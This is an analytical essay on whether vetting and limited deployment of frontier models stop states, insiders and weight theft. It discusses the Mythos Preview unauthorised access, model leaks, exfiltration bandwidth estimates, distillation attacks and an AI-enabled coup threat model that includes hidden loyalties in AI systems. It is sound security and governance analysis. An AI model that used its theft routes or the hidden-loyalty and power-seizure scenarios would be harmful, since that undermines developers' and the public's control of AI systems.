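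A state that wants to apply openly can set up a front organisation, and several governments already have the skills. In one influence operation, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator created a front human rights group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. A China-based user drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau arranged purchases through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong to hide the customer's identity from European suppliers.

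The Chinese spies of 2025 pretended to work for security-testing firms, which Anthropic's Red Team tier now serves. Running a firm that meets that tier's requirements costs more than lying to a model and leaves records, but the cost would still be small for a state, a fraction of the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation. A firm that did real work for real clients would also have genuine documents.

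Ordinary contractors do some state work, so the state needs no front. Anthropic judged, with low or medium confidence, that contractors with government clients ran two of the Chinese surveillance operations it found. A contractor may be an established company with honest accounts and qualified staff. Some applicants also would not know whom their work served. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Those who did could have described their intentions truthfully and still passed a screen.

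An invitation-only programme closes these routes. Anthropic chose Glasswing's launch partners for the systems they run and protect, so a front company would never have been among them. This is the strongest objection to the view that vetting leaves states largely unaffected. A state would instead have to break into a member organisation, place or recruit someone there, or steal the model, all of which take more effort and carry a greater risk of exposure than opening an account.

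State groups have experience breaking into organisations like the members. The Russian operator mainly abused the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services, then registered its own devices with the victims' organisations to keep its access. It took mail from at least eight of those organisations. The Chinese group of 2025 attacked technology companies and financial institutions, and several Glasswing partners are in the same sectors. Those partners probably defend themselves better than most, but a state can try all of them and needs to break into only one.

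An intruder using a member's account would still have to avoid attracting attention. The 2025 campaign suggests that a state running dozens of attacks through the account would eventually be detected. A few sessions looking for flaws in a widely used product would be harder to spot, because many members do the same work every day. Monitoring limits how much a state can do through a hijacked account, but may not stop it from finding a few valuable flaws. If the member were exempt from data retention, the developer would have even less to examine.

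### How much a state gains

Keeping a state away from a model achieves little if the state has a good substitute. States employ their own experts, and some can run their own models. A China-based military researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, at one point using targets in Taiwan. The researcher used Claude but also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Mali's surveillance platform also runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further design work but did not shut the platform down.

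Still, these users would have had little reason to use covert access if their own models had been as good. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but they show that demand for American models is widespread among researchers in those countries, even when they have others.

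Withholding stronger models can limit the help a user gets, as one biological case shows. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Automated filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that they helped mostly with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design. Vetting that kept the researcher from using an unfiltered model would have had much the same effect as the filters.

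How much AI helps also depends on the state. A large intelligence service can already write malware, and AI lets it work faster and on more targets. A poorer government may gain engineers it never had, as the case of the single consultant in Mali shows. In northern Yemen, a cell that Anthropic did not tie to a government used several instances of Claude to write, research and review guidance software for rockets. When a test launch apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Groups like these have worse substitutes than China or Russia does, and probably less practice at setting up fronts, so vetting should keep out more of them.

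Even short access can have lasting effects. Before Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. A state that had access to a restricted cyber model for a week could still be exploiting the software flaws it found months later, unless someone else had found and fixed them.

### Which actors developers plan for

Many developers publish policies that set out which model abilities would require extra precautions. Zhang compared how twelve of these policies describe the people who might misuse a model. The table includes five of the twelve.

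| Developer | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone without expertise in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | From people with basic technical training to well-resourced, well-staffed groups | No actor described |
| Google | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors |
| Microsoft | From moderately skilled people to experts with doctorates | From low-skilled people to well-resourced experts |
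| OpenAI | Novices, experts and terrorists | Individuals acting alone and professional hackers |

In the passages that Zhang collected, only Google's policy names states, although terms such as "well-resourced" could include them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor for either kind of harm. Magic, a smaller developer, gives the most specific description, of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. These differences affect vetting, because a programme designed to exclude such an undergraduate may not stop an intelligence service.

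In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain the most from a model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal it. If that is right, vetting addresses the group that matters most for these weapons. For cyberattacks, Google says a model might interest well-resourced states, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage if one escaped. It therefore thinks the benefits of the strictest security probably don't justify slowing innovation.

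Google also says that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large or public ones. This is reasonable for amateurs and accidental leaks but less clear for states. A short list of users leaves fewer ways in, but an intelligence service could also use it to choose which organisations to attack.

Anthropic's policy for weapons of mass destruction has a higher threshold for substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs". The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model, gives new weapon designs, much faster work and lower technical barriers as examples of such help. Automated tests no longer helped to determine whether the model could provide it, because the model's scores were too high to be informative. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold but could not confidently rule out such help, and it warned that the margin was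 narrowing.

That judgement relied partly on trials with experts, who resemble a state programme's staff more closely than novices do. In one trial, twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. However, the expert graders generally didn't consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

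In another trial, specialists wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 worrying, a limit it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. The result was well above both limits. But a few experts working for three days are very different from a government laboratory with years to correct its errors, so these trials can't establish how much a state would gain.

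For now, the evidence that states gain from AI is stronger for hacking and surveillance than for weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons could still account for most of the expected harm if a model even slightly raised the chance that a government program would succeed, because the harm from a successful program would be so large.

### Vetting by nationality

In June 2026 the US government tried to keep foreign states out with a much broader rule. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order of 12 June, which required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. The government was concerned about a way of bypassing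 Fable 5's safeguards on cyber tasks, a problem Anthropic called narrow.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of sorting customers by nationality. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The bar on foreign nationals ended on 1 July. Because Anthropic never applied the rule user by user, the episode provides no evidence about how well filtering by nationality would work.

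Nationality is easy to verify but a poor guide to who works for a hostile state. The rule excluded engineers from allied countries and some of the people who had built the models, but it would not exclude an American citizen recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The rule is also hard to apply inside a company because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees who never log in to it.

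The best argument for checking nationality is that it makes access harder to get. The operators in Anthropic's reports got around a regional block by renting a server. A passport check would force them to find a willing citizen or steal someone's identity, and either would give investigators a lead. Excluding all foreign nationals would also guard against governments that a list of rival countries would miss, such as the United Arab Emirates. A developer could get much of this benefit by verifying everyone's identity and looking more closely at a few applicants, without excluding most of the world's security researchers.

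### What states do to the total

The sum for expected misuse harm shows how much a partial barrier against states is worth. In this invented example, low-resource actors and states pose equal danger before vetting. Each of 1,000 low-resource actors gains an uplift of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, and each success causes 1 unit of harm. Each of five state groups gains an uplift of 0.01, and each success causes 20 units. Vetting cuts the chance of access from 1 to 0.02 for the low-resource actors and from 1 to 0.8 for the states.

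Before vetting: (1,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 1) + (5 × 1 × 0.01 × 20) = 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0

After vetting: (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 1) + (5 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 20) = 0.02 + 0.80 = 0.82

Expected harm falls by 59%. The table shows what happens when the assumptions about states change.

| Assumptions about states | Harm before | Harm after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units per success | 2.0 | 0.82 | 59% |
| 100 units per success | 6.0 | 4.02 | 33% |
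| 100 units, access cut to 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.52 | 58% |
| 100 units, uplift of only 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 72% |

With these cuts in access, the percentage fall in harm depends only on the share *s* of the original harm that states cause. The fall is 0.98 − 0.78*s*, which ranges from 98% if states cause none of the harm to 20% if they cause all of it.

The percentage can be misleading, however. When the harm from a state success rises from 20 units to 100, vetting reduces total harm by 33% instead of 59%, yet it prevents 1.98 units of harm instead of 1.18. A modest barrier against a very dangerous actor can prevent more harm than an almost complete barrier against a minor one. In the 100-unit case, cutting the states' access from 0.8 to 0.5 would prevent another 1.5 units, more than the total prevented by excluding the low-resource actors.

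After vetting, states account for about 98% of the remaining harm even in the 20-unit case. Stricter checks on individuals would then achieve almost nothing, because they could remove at most 0.02 more units. The developer would do better to protect the accounts of organisations it has already approved and monitor how they use the model.

The least certain number is the 0.8 chance that a state gets access. It may be about right for a scheme that takes applications from thousands of organisations, because a convincing front organisation could pass the screen and at least one member is likely to have a login stolen. For a programme of fifty invited companies, the true figure could be much lower, because the resellers, rented servers and false accounts used in the documented cases would not have worked.

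## Does it stop insiders and trusted users who pass access on?

A state that can't get onto a developer's list of vetted users can try to recruit an insider. Vetting lowers an applicant's chance of getting access, but insiders already have access, so vetting is weaker against them than against anyone else who might deliberately misuse a restricted model.

One weakness is that a developer checks people when they apply, and their circumstances can change afterwards. Someone who passed honestly in April may by December have debts, a grievance against an employer, or an offer from a rival company. Many people who pass access on will mean no harm. They may lend a login to a curious friend or a colleague who isn't on the list.

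Anthropic also assesses an organisation once and, after approving it, relies on it to choose and check the staff who get access.

Vetted users have given their names, and most have a job and a professional reputation to lose, so an average insider is probably much less likely to misuse a model than an average stranger who goes looking for a stolen key. But insiders already have access, and those in the upper tiers face fewer safeguards than the public.

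### The Mythos Preview case

The best-known failure involved Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the best-known limited deployment scheme. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source, and the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, the group met in a Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models.

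SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group got into Claude Mythos by using a forum member's credentials together with information from a data breach at another firm. The member worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. That access came from testing models for Anthropic, not through any of the roughly fifty organisations in Project Glasswing, so even perfect vetting of those organisations would not have kept the group out.

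The group seems to have done little with the model. Bloomberg's source mentioned "building simple websites", a detail repeated in Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026), and The Next Web reported that the members described themselves as curious. SiliconANGLE adds that they reportedly avoided offensive tasks so as not to be detected. If so, they understood that Anthropic watches for dangerous requests. Such monitoring catches harmful use but is much less likely to catch an unauthorised person who is using the model harmlessly or waiting to misuse it.

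Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the vendor. It did not confirm that the group had used the model, although a live demonstration to reporters is hard to explain otherwise. The claim that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models comes from Bloomberg's source and a member of the Discord server.

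The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after first gaining it. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists or not long before they did. The late discovery damages the case for limited deployment more than the original lapse does, because a developer can only cut off access that it has noticed.

Security specialists were unsurprised. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies and that each company added made a leak more likely. Lindner also concluded that if a random forum had got in, China already had. This does not quite follow, because the forum happened to include somebody whose job helped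 it get in. A foreign intelligence service would have had to find such a person, though it would have been looking harder.

Evidence of Chinese access is thin. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person familiar with the matter who said that the June export order came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which organisation this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in talks about the order. Fortune (2026) summarised the same reporting differently, as a suspicion that the group had used the method Amazon found for bypassing a model's safeguards. That method concerned Fable 5, which was on public sale. If Fortune's version is accurate, the episode was a failure of safeguards and did not involve vetting.

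Albergotti's article does not mention how the April investigation ended. The forum's members were hobbyists, but the criminal groups that Anthropic warned about in September are looking for the same kind of opening.

### When a trusted recipient leaks the whole model

Recipients of restricted models had leaked them before, and two of those leaks were worse in one respect because the recipients had the model weights.

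Meta announced the LLaMA family of language models on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to people at universities, laboratories, public bodies and charities, and considered applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the files spread quickly. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

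Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those that people had already downloaded. Within weeks, hobbyists had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk. By July, Meta had released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak caused no documented major harm, largely because the models of 2023 could not do much that was dangerous. A leak of weights on the scale of Mythos would be more dangerous.

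In the second case, in late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong, unexplained language model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed on X that it was an old Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file to its recipient. Mistral did not press for the file's removal, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

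The Mistral leak resembles the Mythos one. In both, a developer trusted a company, and a person the developer had probably never assessed passed something on, apparently out of enthusiasm. Customers judge their own staff mainly by the risks to themselves, and an employee who would never steal from the firm may see little wrong in sharing an interesting model.

Mistral's customer had a copy of the model's weights, as did everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The Discord group had only a connection to a model on someone else's computers, which would stop working as soon as the operator closed it. Most limited deployment in 2026 gives users this kind of hosted access, so an ordinary vetted user has no copy to leak, though outside thieves can still steal weights from developers.

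### Staff at the developers

Limited deployment has almost no effect on what a dishonest engineer at the developer can do, because the vetting scheme does not cover the developer's own employees. They use new models during internal deployment, often before the safeguards are finished, and would have the same access regardless of whether or how widely the company later released the model.

Two criminal cases show that insiders are a real risk, though both concern company secrets rather than misuse of a model. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to prosecutors, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The engineer allegedly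 had no authority to enter the room but appeared on camera near it on several dates. Five days after the discovery, the engineer allegedly went in and looked behind the television. Security staff then opened a bag left in another room and, according to the complaint, found a similar device next to the engineer's wallet and ID.

The prosecutors also cite the engineer's questions to a workplace tool about meeting rooms and calendars. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to capture conversations about the company's technology. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept speech. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the allegations. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding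 recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages covered the chips and computing systems that Google uses to train AI. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

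Bloomberg's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that on the trial's opening day, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were treating violations of company rules as crimes. The lawyers did not argue that the copying was proper, and the jury rejected their defense.

Google hired Ding in 2019, about three years before the copying started, so even the most thorough vetting interview at that point would probably have found nothing. The copying went on for eleven months, and Google did not catch him until the end of 2023. Employers in this position depend on noticing unusual behaviour, as a developer does with its vetted users.

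Two prosecutions cannot show how common such conduct is, because they cover only people who were caught. Large developers also employ thousands of people who have not done this.

### How the chance of a leak grows

Even if nearly everyone on a list is trustworthy, a long list makes some failure likely. Suppose that each of *m* organisations has *k* users, and that each user has a probability *p* of passing access on in a given year, whether on purpose or through carelessness. If the users act independently, the chance of at least one leak in the year is

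1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐᵏ

If 50 organisations each have 100 users, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*p*) of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak among the 5,000 users is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. If each organisation names only 10 users, the chance falls to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a scheme can be careful about every user and still leak.

How long a leak lasts matters as much as how likely it is. The table shows the average number of leaks a year multiplied by their length, for leaks that the developer stops after 14 days (roughly the minimum in the Mythos case) and after one day.

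| Organisations × users | Chance of a leak in a year | Days of leaked access a year, 14 days each | Days of leaked access a year, 1 day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 10 | 5% | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 50 × 100 | 39% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 200 × 100 | 86% | 28 | 2 |
| 2,000 × 100 | Almost 100% | 280 | 20 |

For the scheme with 5,000 users, catching each leak within a day reduces the leaked time slightly more than removing nine-tenths of the users does, without burdening honest users. However, a determined person can find many software flaws in a day.

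Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the chance of a leak depends heavily on it. With the same 5,000 users, the chance would be 99% if *p* were 1 in 1,000 and 5% if it were 1 in 100,000. The one observation from Mythos suggests that the example, which sets *p* at 1 in 10,000, is too optimistic. Under those assumptions, the probability of a leak on any particular day is about 1 in 730, yet the real one came on the day of the announcement.

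That could be bad luck, but more probably the risk is very uneven. It is highest when a model is new and famous, and among people who know enthusiasts. The user count was also wrong, because the person whose credentials the group used was not on any list of Glasswing members. To estimate its exposure, a developer has to count evaluators, data contractors and cloud suppliers as well as customers.

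The sum also leaves out thieves who steal a member's login without an insider's help. In an earlier example, that risk was 0.5% a year for each organisation, which gives a 22% chance of at least one such theft a year among 50 members. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring in a year is 53%.

### What a developer can do about it

The best defense of limited deployment is that a developer can manage leaks when few people have access. It can log what a few thousand known users do, learn what is normal for each, investigate unusual activity and close any account that is leaking access. Meta could do none of this after LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023.

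Providers can revoke access to a hosted model quickly, and can do so for some organisations while others keep it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the US government's export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, some early testers kept the preview, including the network company Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

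A provider can close an account only after detecting misuse, and closing it does not undo what the user has already learned from the model. The Mythos group's two weeks of access show how slow detection can be when unauthorised users are discreet and come in through a vendor. Detection was difficult partly because the vendor's systems stood between Anthropic and the users, so Anthropic may not have held the records that would have shown an unfamiliar user.

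Outside evaluators need deep access to do their job, but that access can be misused or leaked. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that testers who get too little access and time can miss dangerous abilities, and report that two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also accept that a malicious evaluator could use a version of a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and that leaked details of a model's safety filters would help other attackers. They think such leaks are unlikely and manageable, but they made that judgement three months before the Mythos case.

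The remedies they list come from industries that already let auditors see secrets. Evaluators get only the access their task requires, through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Their accounts expire automatically, and an audit trail records who connected and what they did. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, recommends much the same, with limits on time and on the data shared. An account that expires at the end of each evaluation would help most against credentials that would otherwise still work after they were needed. It would help less against an employee who shares a login during the evaluation, which is closer to what seems to have happened in April.

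Customers who are exempt from data retention pose another problem, because an investigator would have no records to examine after a leak. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a partial answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such a system can flag a dangerous request as it arrives, but it is less suited to reconstructing a month of unremarkable use by an unauthorized person.

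### Exclusive access and the abuse of power

Every additional user is another possible leak, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that a very short list of users is also dangerous. If only a few people can use the most powerful models, they could use them to seize control of a country.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a would-be ruler now needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many of them can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. The paper describes three ways AI might enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or someone inside an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty. The third way is exclusive access, where senior people at a developer or in government have sole use of superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy,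 persuasion or hacking, and build up their power until nobody can stop them.

Vetting can't address this, because the people involved run the scheme or appoint those who do. Restriction could even make it worse. If the public, the courts, the press and rival parties have only weaker models, they may not understand what the few with stronger models can do, or be able to defend themselves against it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that they also set rules against misuse and check models for hidden loyalties.

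An obvious objection is that Mythos Preview makes nothing like this possible. Finding software flaws is far from commanding an army, and Anthropic expected rivals to match the model within 6 to 12 months. The argument depends on a much larger lead, which might arise if AI took over AI research and one project quickly pulled far ahead. Even then, public release would not clearly solve the problem, since it would give the same abilities to every criminal and hostile state. Limited deployment also concentrates access less than keeping a model entirely private, as developers do by default before any release.

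Still, the way governments obtained Mythos gives some support to the worry. By late April the US National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, reportedly had access, while CISA, which helps protect the country's infrastructure from hackers, did not. That order was odd if the stated purpose was to give defenders a head start. Disputed reports that, by July, the administration was choosing who could use the newest models add to the worry.

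A developer can limit both dangers if it considers the number of users and the number of organisations separately. The chance of a leak depends on how many people have access, while protection against an abuse of power depends more on how many independent organisations do. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, 200 organisations with 10 users each would have an 18% chance of a leak in a year. That is less than half the chance for 50 organisations with 100 users each, and four times as many organisations could see what the model does.

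Independence is the harder condition to meet, because members of a scheme can use the model only as long as the developer and its government allow it. The power to revoke access makes leaks manageable, but it was also used to cut off ENISA in June.

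## Does it prevent theft of a model or its abilities?

Limited deployment makes distillation harder because it reduces the large supply of answers needed to train an imitation of the model. Vetting users doesn't stop someone who copies the weights, since they have the model itself and don't need an account. A developer can close an account that leaks access to a model on its own computers, but it can't shut off a stolen copy or an imitation running elsewhere.

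### Why vetting hardly affects weight theft

Weights are worth stealing because training a leading model costs far more than running one. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimate that running a stolen model of that generation would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or less than $5,000 per billion. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

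Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods range from exploiting outdated software to bribery, armed break-ins and a military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable to control a device remotely. Eight are probably beyond criminals but feasible for leading states. Only three clearly depend on sending the model requests: distillation, reconstructing the weights from the outputs, and prompts that trick the system into running code. Limited deployment makes those three harder but has little effect on the other 35.

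A model's weights can be stolen even if it has no outside users. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model for coding and other work, alongside Mythos 5. A spy who wants the best model available would target the unreleased one, and limiting customer access would not stop them.

Limited deployment may still help a little to protect weights from theft, because a model that serves the whole public needs many copies in many data centres. Nevo and colleagues consider it critical to keep all copies in a few closely watched systems. That is easier with fifty customers than with millions.

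A small service also sends out less data, which makes stolen weights harder to hide in its traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and that 5,000 vetted users each receive 100 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token. The service then sends out 2 megabytes a second. If the developer caps outgoing data at that rate, a thief who used all of it would need about 12 days to copy the weights. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need almost four months. A public service with a thousand times the traffic would need a cap a thousand times higher, and the same thefts would take 17 minutes and under three hours, respectively.

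The benefit of limited deployment depends on how tightly the developer caps the model's output, and heavy use by its own staff would require a higher cap. Nevo and colleagues include output limits enforced by hardware among the measures for their second-highest level of security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's outputs that would increase the time needed to copy its weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. A developer could apply such checks to a public model too. Neither measure helps against physical theft of a hard drive containing the weights.

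### Which thieves developers plan to stop

Nevo and colleagues match their five levels of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, such as a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee, and one at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading states. Readers can use the levels to compare developers' security promises.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted the ASL-3 security standard to protect model weights against non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. That month the company also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

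Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to show that the model did not much increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state that already has its own weapons laboratories, but less plausible when a developer withholds a model because of its hacking ability, which a state could use immediately.

Despite the exclusions, Anthropic still guards against insiders. Its published controls require several people to approve access to weights, and that access is temporary. Researchers get tools that don't expose the weights directly, and fake weights serve as bait for intruders. These measures would stop many dishonest employees, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would stop a skilled one.

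The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections or better. Anthropic thinks security should be roughly at SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It recommends this to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to it alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the meantime, it is funding ambitious security research.

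Google's approach is similar. It recommends SL4 for AI that can automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it. For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends SL2, which covers professional criminals who attack opportunistically. Nevo and colleagues warn that SL2 does not account for insiders, although insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) approves of Google explaining its choices, but finds Google's phrase "generally aligned" with RAND's levels vague. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists.

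According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers have committed to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Outsiders cannot easily check how secure the weights are. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies do not disclose their actual security levels and that some weights are still on researchers' own laptops, though this is becoming less common.

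Protection against theft by a determined state is still some years away. A task force of about 100 engineers and security specialists, some from leading AI companies, published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a developer will be able to switch to such protection within six months of deciding to.

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading developer's weights by breaking in. This is somewhat reassuring, since many attackers would have wanted them. But Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks never become public. A state that had stolen weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret while using them.

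### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral showed how an outsider might get close to a model. Cathedral was founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency and sells AI security tools to government and business. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft report obtained by the *Washington Post*. Cathedral, which was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into the company's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in business software made by other firms.

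The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a longer account of the *Post*'s reporting, adds details that favour Anthropic. Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company cut off access the same day, a great improvement on April, when outsiders used Mythos Preview for two weeks. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

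Cathedral wrote that ordinary business software could compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security, broken the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, who had reviewed Amazon's findings on Fable 5 in June, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought that the problem was real and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

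Anthropic has reasonable grounds to dispute the risk to its weights, since the attackers failed against its own software and nothing suggests that they got near a model. But they stopped after showing that they could get in, and a thief would have continued. Salary records and private messages would help a spy choose whom to bribe or impersonate, and RAND lists both bribery and impersonation as ways to steal weights. The Slack messages included discussions of advanced models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that valuable research know-how is spread across messages and documents and can leak through a short conversation.

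The route is also awkward for Anthropic's policy, which gives central control of outside applications as an example of how to prevent opportunistic theft of weights. Anthropic expected to keep meeting that standard.

The customer list made no difference, because the same flaws would have let Cathedral in if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone or had never announced it.

### Learning from a model's answers

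A company that wants to distil a stronger model writes a large set of prompts, sends them to that model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to give similar answers. The stronger model can also grade the company's model on tasks, and the company uses the grades in further training. Developers routinely use these methods on their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about using them on a competitor's model without permission.

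Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. They had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
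| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

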